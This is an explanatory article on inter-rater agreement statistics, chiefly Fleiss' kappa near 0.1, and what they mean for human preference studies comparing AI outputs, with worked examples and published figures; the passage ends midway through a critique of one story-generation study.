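# Low agreement between human judges of AI outputs: what a Fleiss' kappa near 0.1 means for preference studies

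## How preference studies work and how agreement is calculated

A preference study evaluates AI systems by asking people which of two outputs is better. Researchers use this method when there is no answer key, as with summaries, translations, chatbot replies or generated images. Because people differ in their answers, careful researchers report both the result (for example, that system A won 56% of the comparisons) and how much people agreed. They often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which equals 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than random answers would. In studies of AI outputs, kappa is often near 0.1. Some readers will dismiss a result with agreement this low, while others will reply that 56% of several thousand votes is unlikely to happen by chance. Both need to know what kappa measures to judge whether the result is reliable.

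### From votes to a ranking

A typical study starts with a set of prompts, perhaps 200 questions of the kind people ask a chatbot. Two systems answer every prompt. These may be different models or two versions of the same model, such as before and after an extra round of training. A prompt and its two outputs make one item. The researchers hide the systems' names, shuffle which output appears on the left, and show each item to several human judges (also called annotators, raters or labelers). Three judges per item is common. Different items may have different judges, for example when researchers use a crowdsourcing website, where people do short tasks for pay.

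Researchers also have to decide which answers a judge can give. In a forced choice, the only answers are A and B, so a judge who sees no difference has to guess, and the guess is recorded in the same way as a considered opinion. Other studies add a "tie" button or use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". These decisions affect both the result and the measured agreement.

Researchers then average the judgments into a win rate, the share of judgments that prefer system A over system B. They usually either drop ties or count each one as half a win for each system. Some researchers take the majority answer on each item and count items instead of individual judgments. To rank more than two systems, researchers compare them in pairs and combine the win rates.

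Preference votes can be used to compare two answers to a single prompt (the instance level) or two systems across all prompts (the system level). Suppose one prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. System A gives three short steps, and system B gives a page with warnings about dyes. Two judges prefer A and one prefers B, so the evidence about which answer is better consists of three votes. Now suppose the study has 500 such prompts, and A collects 825 of the 1,500 votes, or 55%. All 1,500 votes are evidence about which system people prefer on average.

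Judges can agree perfectly on individual items even when neither system wins overall. Suppose the three judges agree on all 500 items, and A and B each win 250. Kappa is then 1, its maximum, although the systems are tied. Kappa measures how consistently judges choose the better output for each item, and it contains no information about which system won more items.

### Raw agreement, chance agreement and kappa

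The simplest measure is raw agreement. With two judges, it is the share of items on which they give the same answer. With three or more, often only some of the judges agree on an item, so psychologists and statisticians count the pairs of judges who agree, a method that goes back to Joseph Fleiss in 1971. Three judges make three pairs. All three pairs agree if every judge chooses A, but only one does if the judges split two to one.

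In general, suppose n judges see item i and x of them give a certain answer. They form x(x − 1)/2 agreeing pairs, out of n(n − 1)/2 possible ones. So the agreement on item i is

P(i) = [sum over answers of x(x − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

and the raw agreement of the study, Po, is the average of P(i) over all items.

Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone because people who answer at random also agree some of the time, as *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains. Two people who choose at random between two equally popular answers will match half the time, and with three such answers, a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95% of all answers fall into one of two categories, random answers with those frequencies match on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items, so an observed agreement of 90%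 is slightly worse than chance.

Chance agreement, Pe, is therefore the sum of the squared overall shares of the answers:

Pe = [share of A]² + [share of B]² (+ [share of ties]², if there are ties)

Fleiss' kappa puts the two together:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is the agreement observed beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0.1 therefore means that the judges' agreement was a tenth of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa is negative when judges agree less often than expected by chance. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025), it ranges from −1/(n − 1) to 1 for n judges, so the minimum for three judges is −0.5.

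Papers sometimes confuse the names of Fleiss' kappa and several related coefficients. Scott's pi is for two judges and computes chance agreement from their pooled answers. Cohen's kappa is also for two judges but computes chance agreement from each judge's own frequencies. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, and it can handle missing answers and ordered scales.

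Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa usually differ only slightly. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and agree on 70. One uses "statement" 40 times and the other 30 times, so Scott's pi is 0.341 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, nevertheless object to Cohen's formula on principle. They argue that it includes each person's own habits in the baseline, so two people with systematically different habits can score higher than two people with the same habits.

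Alpha can differ a good deal more when judges use a scale, because it can take into account how far apart their answers are. Fleiss' kappa counts every disagreement equally, so "A is slightly better" against "A is much better" is as much a disagreement as "A is much better" against "B is much better". Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive each article made a political challenger look. Alpha is 0.48 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories. It rises to 0.76 if their order is taken into account, because most of the disagreements were one step apart.

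Alpha is also useful when answers are missing. The standard form of Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of judges on every item, so researchers who use it have to drop incomplete items. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half the answers at random from three simulated data sets. Alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa, computed on the remaining complete items, was off by more than 20% in all three. The two coefficients are nearly identical on complete data with unordered answers.

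### Forty items, three judges

A small forced-choice study illustrates a kappa of 0.1. Three judges vote on each of 40 items.

| Votes (A–B) | Items | Agreeing judge pairs per item | Agreeing judge pairs in all | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 6 | 3 of 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 0–3 | 7 | 3 of 3 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 2–1 | 15 | 1 of 3 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 1–2 | 12 | 1 of 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
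| Total | 40 | | 66 of 120 | 60 | 60 |

Raw agreement is 66/120 = 0.55. Each system received half of the 120 votes, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Then

κ = (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10.

The three judges were unanimous on 13 of the 40 items, about a third, and split two to one on the other 27. If each judge had flipped a coin, we would expect them to be unanimous a quarter of the time, or on about 10 items. The study's agreement beyond chance therefore amounts to about three extra unanimous items.

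Raw agreement of 55% sounds better than a kappa near 0.1, partly because raw agreement cannot fall below a third in this setup. With three judges and two possible answers, at least two judges must give the same answer on every item, so at least one of the three pairs of judges always agrees.

A shortcut for two answers gives the same result and brings out something that the pair-counting hides. *Rating experiments in forestry*, a study of how far people agree in marking trees, writes kappa in terms of s, the number of judges who gave one of the two answers on an item, and p, the overall share of that answer:

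κ = 1 − [average of s(n − s)] / [n(n − 1) · p(1 − p)]

Here s(n − s) is 0 on a unanimous item and 2 on a split one, so its average is 27 × 2/40 = 1.35. The denominator is 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and 1 − 1.35/1.5 is again 0.10. The formula doesn't use the judges' identities, so swapping their names on any item leaves kappa unchanged. A study in which the same judge always dissents can therefore have the same kappa as one in which the dissenter changes each time, even though a researcher would want to treat the two very differently.

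Krippendorff's alpha for the same votes is 0.11. It differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because its formula for chance disagreement corrects for the limited number of votes. The difference shrinks as the number of votes grows.

When judges can also answer "tie", the same kappa can correspond to lower raw agreement. If judges use A, B and "tie" equally often, chance agreement is 1/3, and a kappa of 0.1 means a raw agreement of 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.40. So a paper without a tie option may report 55% agreement and a paper with one may report 40%, even though both have a kappa of 0.1. Real judges rarely use the three answers equally, so the effect of ties on published figures is less predictable.

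### Kappa is itself an estimate

The forty items are a sample of those the researchers could have used. Another forty would have given a different kappa, so it matters how much kappa could vary from sample to sample.

Start with judges who answer purely at random, with A and B equally likely. The example has 120 judge pairs. Each pair agrees with probability one half. Knowing that the first and second judge agreed tells nothing about whether the first and third did, so the pairs are uncorrelated and their variances simply add up. The standard error of raw agreement (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is then the square root of 0.25/120, or about 0.046. Going from raw agreement to kappa means dividing by 1 − Pe, which is one half, and this doubles the figure to 0.09. For N items and n judges per item, the standard error of kappa under pure chance comes to

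SE = √[ 2 / (N · n · (n − 1)) ]

The estimate of 0.10 in the example is therefore only slightly more than one standard error above zero. Three judges flipping coins would agree unanimously on 13 or more of the 40 items about 18% of the time, so this evidence alone can't rule out that the judges chose at random, without really looking at the outputs.

With 400 items the standard error drops to 0.03, so a kappa of 0.10 is more than three standard errors from zero and the judges clearly agree more than chance would produce, though only weakly. An estimate of 0.10 reaches the usual 5% significance threshold at about 130 items with three judges, or about 40 items with five, because each added judge forms a pair with every other judge. Two papers can therefore both report κ = 0.1 even though only one has enough data to show that its judges agree beyond chance.

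This formula describes how much kappa estimates vary when the true kappa is zero, so it is right for testing against chance but wrong for putting an interval around a kappa that is clearly above zero. In 81 simulated settings with true values from 0.40 to 0.93, Zapf and colleagues found that intervals built from the conventional standard error missed the true value far too often. They recommend the bootstrap instead. The analyst draws as many items as the study has, at random and with replacement, keeping all the votes on each item together, then computes kappa for this new sample and repeats the process a thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

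For the 40-item example, such an interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. That is wide, but intervals in better-known cases are fairly wide too. Fleiss introduced his coefficient using psychiatric diagnoses of 30 patients, each diagnosed by six raters. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* reports a kappa of 0.43 for those data, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.54.

### "Slight" agreement, and where the labels come from

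Most papers that report a kappa also describe it with an adjective from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). On their scale, values below zero are "poor", 0.00 to 0.20 (including a kappa of 0.1) are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect".

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha for content analysis (the systematic coding of texts and other media), set much higher cut-offs. Researchers may rely on data with agreement of 0.80 or above and draw tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, but should discard anything lower. By this standard, a preference study with a kappa of 0.1, or even 0.5, falls clearly below the minimum.

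Neither set of numbers follows from any theory. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They put 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients in the same class. By Cohen's formula, those counts give kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, so the neurologists' agreement was at most "fair".

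Moons and Vandervieren count more than 92,000 citations of the scale since then. They object that it is based on personal experience and does not adjust for the number of items, categories and judges in a study. In their example, three teachers graded six students' answers with a kappa of 0.69, which the scale labels "substantial". After resampling, they found that the highest label the data supported with 95% confidence was "fair". The interval for the 40-item study above spans three labels, from "poor" to "fair".

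Cut-offs from medicine and media research reached papers about language models largely through Carletta (1996). In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, she urged researchers on discourse and dialogue to adopt kappa from content analysis. Artstein and Poesio describe her proposal as enormously influential. Kappa became the standard coefficient in computational linguistics, and a threshold of 0.67 came with it.

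These thresholds come from fields where a single label has consequences. A neurologist's classification goes into one patient's record. A content analyst's code for an article becomes a data point that later analyses treat as fact. If another coder would have chosen a different code, that data point is in doubt. Hayes and Krippendorff say that testing whether agreement beats chance is irrelevant for such data, because what matters is how far agreement falls short of perfect. That standard is sensible when people will use each label by itself.

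A win rate does not rely on single votes in this way, but the votes from a preference study are often reused. Developers train models on the individual labelled comparisons, and researchers treat the majority answer on each item as correct when they test an automatic judge. Both uses depend on the labels for individual items, so "slight" agreement is a real problem for them. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* states that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

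## What a kappa of 0.1 does and does not imply

Kappa depends on the items as well as the judges, so the same judges can have a kappa near zero on one set of prompts and a much higher one on another. For each item, p is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers system A. If system A gives the short answer about the wine stain and most people want that answer, p might be 0.8. If the two systems wrote almost the same thing, p will be near 0.5. The average of p over all items, m, is the win rate we would measure with unlimited votes.

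The same value of p can reflect different kinds of disagreement. With p = 0.7, 70% of people might firmly prefer A's answer and 30% B's, or everyone might be unsure and choose A seven times out of ten. If each item gets its own random set of judges, kappa is the same in both cases.

### Kappa measures how much the items differ

Two random judges agree on an item if both choose A, which has probability p², or both choose B, which has probability (1 − p)². Together that makes 1 − 2p(1 − p). To average this over items we need the average of p², which equals m² plus the variance of p. So the expected raw agreement is

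Po = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2 · Var(p)

Chance agreement is m² + (1 − m)², or 1 − 2m(1 − m). Subtracting it from Po leaves only the variance term, and dividing by 1 − Pe gives

κ = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

Kraemer (1979) proposed this definition of kappa for a whole population in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, with patients instead of prompts and the chance of a positive diagnosis instead of p. The denominator is the variance of a single vote, if we count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Kappa is therefore the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between items, which statisticians call an intraclass correlation. At 0.1, a tenth of the variation comes from these differences, and the rest comes from who judged the items and from chance. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa are also intraclass correlations,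 and that under Kraemer's model they are equivalent in large samples.

Kraemer also gave kappa a more practical interpretation, as the probability that a second judge chooses A when the first chose A, minus the probability that the second chooses A when the first chose B. At a kappa of 0.1, one judge's vote is therefore weak evidence of what the next will prefer. If the systems are evenly matched, the second judge will choose A 55% of the time after a vote for A and 45% of the time after a vote for B.

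Now suppose that p is 0.7 on every item. System A wins 70% of the votes, and a few hundred votes would be very strong evidence that people prefer it. Raw agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Chance agreement is also 0.58, so kappa is 0. The variance formula also gives 0, because p doesn't vary between items. Kappa can therefore be 0 even when there is a large, real difference between systems.

According to Kraemer, a low kappa can result from poorly trained observers, unclear criteria, a population whose members hardly differ, or a measure that discards information. Forced choices discard information when judges' preferences vary in strength, because the study records only the direction of each preference, and some agreement is lost. In her model, a graded measure with a reliability of 0.70 yields a kappa of at most 0.49 once researchers reduce it to two categories. By the same formula, a kappa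 of 0.1 for evenly matched systems corresponds to a graded reliability of about 0.16. A finer scale would recover some of the lost agreement, but judges with a kappa this low would still disagree a lot.

### "A or B" and "left or right" give different kappas

The formula above assumes that researchers coded each vote by system, as "A" or "B". A data file may instead record which side the judge clicked. Suppose the software puts system A on the left for a random half of the items, and everyone who judges an item sees the same layout. The chance of a "left" vote is then p on half of the items and 1 − p on the other half. It averages 0.5 whatever the win rate is, and the formula becomes

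κ = 4 · [average of (p − 0.5)²]

With p = 0.7 on every item, "left or right" coding gives a kappa of 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, whereas "A or B" coding gives 0. The votes and the raw agreement of 0.58 are the same, but chance agreement drops from 0.58 to 0.50. "Left or right" coding counts a general preference for system A as agreement beyond chance, while "A or B" coding includes it in the chance agreement that the formula subtracts.

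So what does a kappa of 0.1 imply about the win rate? If the coding is "A or B", nothing. If it is "left or right", the average squared distance between p and 0.5 must be 0.025. The win rate can then be at most √0.025, or about 16 points, away from 50%, which leaves anything from 34% to 66%. At either extreme p is the same on every item, and the "A or B" kappa of the same votes would be zero. At a win rate of 50% the two codings agree. In between, a reader who knows the win rate can convert one into the other:

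κ("A or B") = 1 − [1 − κ("left or right")] / [4m(1 − m)]

A "left or right" kappa of 0.10 becomes 0.08 if the win rate is 58%, and only 0.01 if it is 65%.

Readers should therefore check the coding before they interpret a kappa. Labels such as "response 1" and "response 2" are equivalent to left and right if the order was random, which is likely in studies that compare many systems in pairs, because there is no fixed system A. If the software shuffles the sides separately for each judge, rather than once per item, two judges who both prefer A will click on different sides half the time. The "left or right" kappa will then be about zero even if they agree on everything, and only coding by system makes sense.

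Coding votes by system can also mislead when all judges of an item see the same layout. Suppose the judges never read the outputs and click on the left one 66% of the time. System A gets 66% of the votes when it is on the left and 34% when it is on the right, so p varies from item to item and the "A or B" kappa is 0.1. Shuffling the sides separately for each judge would reduce it to zero.

### High raw agreement with a low kappa

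The example with p = 0.7 is a mild case of the prevalence effect, or kappa paradox, in which kappa can be close to zero or negative despite very high raw agreement because one answer dominates. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters check 125 people for a trait. They both find it in 118 people and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but chance agreement is 94.6%, so Scott's pi is −0.03.

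Evaluations of AI produce such numbers as well. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for geographic data on a list of attributes. On one attribute they agreed about 13 of 14 models and on another about all 14, yet Cohen's kappa was 0.00 for both because nearly all the scores were the same. (Perfect agreement can only go with a kappa of zero if every score is identical. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the 0.00 is a convention.)

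Kraemer thinks that the low value correctly describes a population in which there is little to distinguish, and is not a defect of kappa. A diagnostic test that correctly classifies 95% of sick people and 95% of healthy people is, in her view, about as good as medical tests get. If 5% of the population is sick, kappa between two applications of this test is 0.45. If half the population were sick, the same test would have a kappa of 0.81. Moons and Vandervieren cite a 2002 paper by Kraemer and colleagues to make the same point against Gwet, that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population.

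Gwet instead blames the estimate of chance agreement. Kappa's baseline treats every rating as if it might have been random, while he assumes that raters guess only some of the time. In his model, raters answer correctly when they are certain and otherwise choose either answer with equal probability. Chance agreement is then half the probability that at least one of the two raters guessed. Nobody can observe that probability, so he approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of one answer. This approximation is largest when both answers are equally common. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but uses 2π(1 − π) for chance agreement. For the 125 people above, AC1 is 0.94.

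Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given raw agreement, AC1 rises as the answers become more lopsided. It can also be high when the raters' answers are unrelated. In one example, two raters each give a positive answer 90% of the time and disagree on 20% of the cases, the most those frequencies allow, yet AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke conclude that nobody should apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1.

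Simulations don't settle whether AC1 measures agreement more accurately than kappa. When Gwet simulated a trait that 95% of people had and raters who guessed 5% of the time, kappa fell short of the "true" agreement by 32% to 39%, and AC1 by less than 1%. But the true value came from his own model of guessing, so AC1 could be expected to come closest to it, as Vach and Gerke point out. A better argument for AC1 is that its estimates vary less from sample to sample. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who recommend AC1 for that reason when samples are small and one answer dominates.

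For preference studies, the choice between AC1 and kappa usually matters little. If each system gets half of the votes, chance agreement is 0.5 by either formula, so the two coefficients are identical. The 40-item study has an AC1 of 0.10 as well. At a win rate of 58% and an "A or B" kappa of 0.10, AC1 is still only about 0.15. A researcher can't attribute a kappa of 0.1 to prevalence unless one system won by a wide margin or most of the answers were ties. The coefficients differ more when the margin is wide. For p = 0.7 on every item, AC1 is 0.28. But AC1's assumptions fit preferences badly, because there is no correct answer to which of two poems is better, and an even split between two good systems doesn't show that judges were guessing.

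*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a simpler alternative that sets chance agreement at 0.5 for two answers, regardless of how often judges use each one. This coefficient equals 2Po − 1 and is called the G index or PABAK, among other names. Random "left or right" coding gives the same value on average, so a paper that reports Fleiss' kappa with that coding has in effect reported this coefficient.

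### Two studies with the same kappa

Even with a known coding and evenly matched systems, a kappa of 0.1 can describe very different sets of items. Suppose that in one study every item splits the population 66 to 34, with the majority favouring A on half of the items and B on the other half. In a second study, everyone agrees on 10% of the items and the population splits evenly on the other 90%. The variance of p, the share of the population that prefers A on an item, is about 0.025 in both studies, so kappa is about 0.10 in both.

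| | Every item splits 66–34 | 10% clear, 90% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Raw agreement | 55% | 55% |
| Items on which three judges are unanimous | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Items on which ten judges are unanimous | 1.5% | 10.2% |
| Votes that the best possible predictor gets right | 66% | 55% |

Three judges per item are too few to tell these studies apart, because the expected numbers of 3–0 and 2–1 votes are identical. These numbers also match the earlier example, where 13 of 40 items were unanimous. With ten judges per item, the difference would be obvious. Kraemer points out that, in general, identifying the distribution of p takes many independent observations of each subject, which researchers can rarely get.

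The difference matters when the votes are used as labels. In the 66–34 study, each vote has a 66% chance of matching the majority preference, and collecting more votes would identify that preference for nearly every item. In the toss-up study, most items have no majority preference.

It also limits how well an automated judge (a program, often a language model, that predicts which output people will prefer) can do. The best strategy is to name the more popular output every time. In the 66–34 study, this matches a random judge's vote 66% of the time, while two human judges match each other only 55% of the time, because each person gives the popular answer only 66% of the time. In the toss-up study, even a perfect program matches just 55% of the time. For a "left or right" kappa of κ, the best possible match rate is between 0.5 + κ/2, as in the toss-up study, and 0.5 + (√κ)/2, as in the 66–34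 study.

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, although people often assume otherwise. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows this with simulated annotators. Each item had a single numerical feature, and the higher it was, the more likely an annotator was to label the item positive. Two annotators labelled 1,000 items to train a simple statistical model, then both labelled another 100 to test it. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The annotators followed exactly the same rule, so all of their disagreement was noise, and the model's predictions followed that rule without the noise.

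A real program gets this advantage only if it can work out what most people prefer. Richie and colleagues found that the model could fall below the human level when they withheld a second feature that the annotators relied on. But they cite a 2017 review in which Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, across six papers, that beat the agreement between annotators.

### What a panel adds

If one judge is unreliable, researchers can average several. Panel reliability is how closely the averaged answers of a panel of k judges would match those of another panel of the same size, drawn from the same population. The formula is more than a century old and carries the names of Spearman and Brown:

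panel reliability = kκ / [1 + (k − 1)κ]

For votes, the formula follows from the model above. Part of the variance in a panel's vote share for A comes from differences in p between items, and this part is the same for any panel size. The rest comes from which judges are picked, and is inversely proportional to the panel size k. The formula gives reliability, which is the first part as a share of the total. At a kappa of 0.1, reliability is 0.25 for three judges, 0.53 for ten and 0.80 for 36.

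In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. The same 13 people rated every pair in the original version, and researchers have since used only the average rating of each pair. Wong and Paritosh repeated the exercise twice with crowdsourced workers, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two repetitions agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 ratings agreed at 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. For the original data, they calculated a reliability of 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all 13. They also found that two ratings per pair were enough to predict the reliability of larger panels accurately.

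Confusing the agreement between individual raters with the reliability of their average ratings had practical consequences. According to Richie and colleagues, Hill and co-workers noted in 2015 that language models had already reached the level of human agreement on WordSim-353. Hill and co-workers took that level as a ceiling, concluded that the test had little left to measure, and collected a new set of ratings, SimLex-999. But that level was the agreement between individuals, while the scores in the test were averages with a reliability of about 0.95.

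Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both numbers, since the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the panel figure describes the data that people use. They leave open whether Landis and Koch's labels should apply to panels. They also know of no formula for the reliability of majority votes, which are more common than averages in preference studies.

The two imaginary studies suggest why such a formula is hard to find. In the 66–34 study, the majority of three judges picks the more popular output 73% of the time, and the majority answers of two such panels have a kappa of 0.21. That kappa rises towards 1 as the panels grow. In the toss-up study, it stays at 0.10 at any panel size, because the majority on a toss-up is equally likely to favor either output. Kappa alone therefore can't predict what a majority vote will achieve. The average vote avoids this problem, because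 in a large panel it will reliably be close to 50–50 on a toss-up.

A larger panel cannot reveal differences between items if there are none. If p, the probability that a judge prefers A, is 0.7 on every item, then kappa and the reliability of any panel are both 0. A thousand judges per item would show clearly that people prefer A, but their votes could not be used to rank the items by how strongly people prefer it.

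### How precise is the win rate?

Panel reliability is about individual items, while a ranking depends on the win rate over all of them. Its precision follows from the same two sources of variance. With N items and k judges per item, and a different random set of judges for each item, the variance of the win rate is

m(1 − m) · [1 + (k − 1)κ] / (Nk)

where κ is the "A or B" kappa. Take a study with 200 items, three judges per item, a win rate of 58% and a kappa of 0.1. The variance is 0.2436 × 1.2 / 600, and its square root, the standard error, is 2.2 percentage points. The win rate is more than three standard errors above 50%, so A's lead is very unlikely to be luck.

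A higher kappa would make this estimate less precise. If the judges always agreed, the second and third votes on each item would add no information, and the standard error would be 3.5 points. If kappa were 0, all 600 votes would count as independent, and the standard error would be 2.0 points. For a given win rate and number of votes, low agreement on individual items does not harm the comparison between systems, so a kappa of 0.1 is not by itself a reason to discard a 58% win rate.

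But the calculation assumes that the judges differ only from item to item. People may also have tastes that favour one system throughout, for example because they like long answers and system A writes long ones. Statisticians call this a system-by-judge interaction. Suppose that the judges' individual win rates for A average 58%, with a standard deviation of 0.10. About two thirds of judges would then prefer A on between 48% and 68% of the items. If R judges each made an equal share of the judgments, this interaction would add 0.10²/R, or 0.01/R, to the variance of the overall win rate.

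| Who gave the 600 votes | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with no personal lean | 2.2 points | 54% to 62% |
| 30 judges with leans | 2.9 points | 52% to 64% |
| 3 judges with leans | 6.2 points | 46% to 70% |

The lead is still clear with 30 judges, but with only three the study can't show which system people prefer, even though it has the same number of votes and the same win rate. More prompts would hardly help. If the three judges judged 2,000 items instead of 200, the standard error would only drop to 5.8 points. The extra uncertainty comes from the choice of judges. It wouldn't matter if researchers only wanted to know what these three people like, but they nearly always want to generalise to other users.

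Kappa cannot show which of these cases holds. Leans of this size would lower the three-judge study's kappa by about 0.01, which is less than its standard error of about 0.04 with 200 items. A higher kappa does not rule out such differences either. Vanbelle and colleagues discuss an example in which five obstetricians classified 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. One of them called 60% of the recordings abnormal, against 30% to 45% for the others. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 without that person and 0.44 with all five, and the 0.44 alone could easily be mistaken for moderate disagreement among all of them. Vanbelle and colleagues could see the difference because the data listed each obstetrician's answers separately. In a preference study, the equivalent check is to calculate a win rate for each judge, which requires a record of who cast each vote.

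## Published agreement figures and what moves them

Published agreement figures range from near zero to nearly perfect. This variation comes partly from the judges and partly from the systems they compare, the choice of items and how agreement is calculated.

### The range of published figures

People often disagree about the quality of creative or scholarly work, whether or not an AI produced it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures for many kinds of writing judgment. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes had a kappa of 0.19, and manuscript reviewers had an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of peer review. Agreement is much higher when judges can check the answer. Five annotators who verified factual claims had a kappa of 0.68, and three people who labelled the purpose of 548 citations had a kappa of 0.72.

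A preference between two AI outputs usually mixes taste with things a judge can check, and recent kappas mostly lie between these extremes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare deep-research reports, which AI systems write after searching many sources. Raters compared dementia-care dialogues in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) and the aesthetic quality of images in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). Agreement was much lower in Gurung and Lapata's *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), where people compared continuations of novels, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where participants chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

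| Study | Judges | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 3 per pair | 400 | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Lv and colleagues | 3 per pair, from a pool of 16 | 5,651 | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | 5 per pair | 612 | Fleiss' kappa 0.37 |
| Gurung and Lapata | 3 per pair | 20 | Fleiss' kappa 0.10 (characters) to 0.22 (creativity) |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 288 participants in all | 50 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.12 |

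Agreement can also vary a lot within a study. Lv and colleagues drew on the same 16 experts for every topic, but kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

Many papers give only raw agreement. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists six benchmarks for AI research assistants, including its own, whose makers checked them against human preferences. Four of the papers report raw agreement, from 55% to 84%, one reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, and one gives no agreement figure.

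Raw agreement percentages are hard to compare across studies because the same percentage can correspond to very different kappas. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests AI systems that rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. When more than one person judged the same pair, they agreed 59.1% of the time. Kappa would be 0.18 if there were two answers and people used them equally often, or 0.39 if "tie" was a third answer and people used all three equally often.

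A lopsided result, by contrast, lowers kappa for the same rate of agreement. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and any two of them agreed 76.8% to 84.8% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, the kappas would be 0.54 to 0.70. But if 80% of the votes went to the same system and the analyst coded them by system, chance agreement would be 68% and the kappas only 0.28 to 0.53.

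In an often-quoted 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they agreed with their annotators about chatbot replies 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.26 if both answers were equally common. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to study how people read such replies before choosing one. Its participants matched the original labels 59% of the time and agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.25. Agreement therefore seems somewhat higher for general chat than in the two lowest studies in the table, but still low.

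### How authors defend a kappa near 0.1

Gurung and Lapata trained a language model to plan the next chapter of a novel before a second model wrote it. They compared these chapters with ones written without a plan, ones written from an untrained model's plan, and ones written by a model fine-tuned on real chapters. Judges who worked in creative writing chose between the continuations on several criteria. Kappa was 0.102 for characters, 0.180 for plot and 0.218 for creativity. With 20 pairs and three judges, the standard error under chance agreement is about 0.13, or somewhat less if ties were common, so the lowest value is compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

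They defend this by saying that they measured agreement on the two systems closest in quality, the untrained planner and no plan. Agreement does tend to be lower when systems are close, as explained below. But this defends the main result only if the comparisons behind it were easier to judge. The most important one doesn't look easier, since the trained planner beat the untrained one with a preference probability of 64.7%, while the untrained planner beat no plan with 66.7%.

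The small number of votes is a bigger problem for that result than the low kappa. The main study had 20 pairs per comparison and one judgment per pair. The 64.7% figure would correspond to 11 wins and 6 losses, presumably with three ties, and coin flips would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The trained planner's 76.5% win rate against no plan would be 13 wins out of 17, which coin flips would match or beat only 2.5% of the time.

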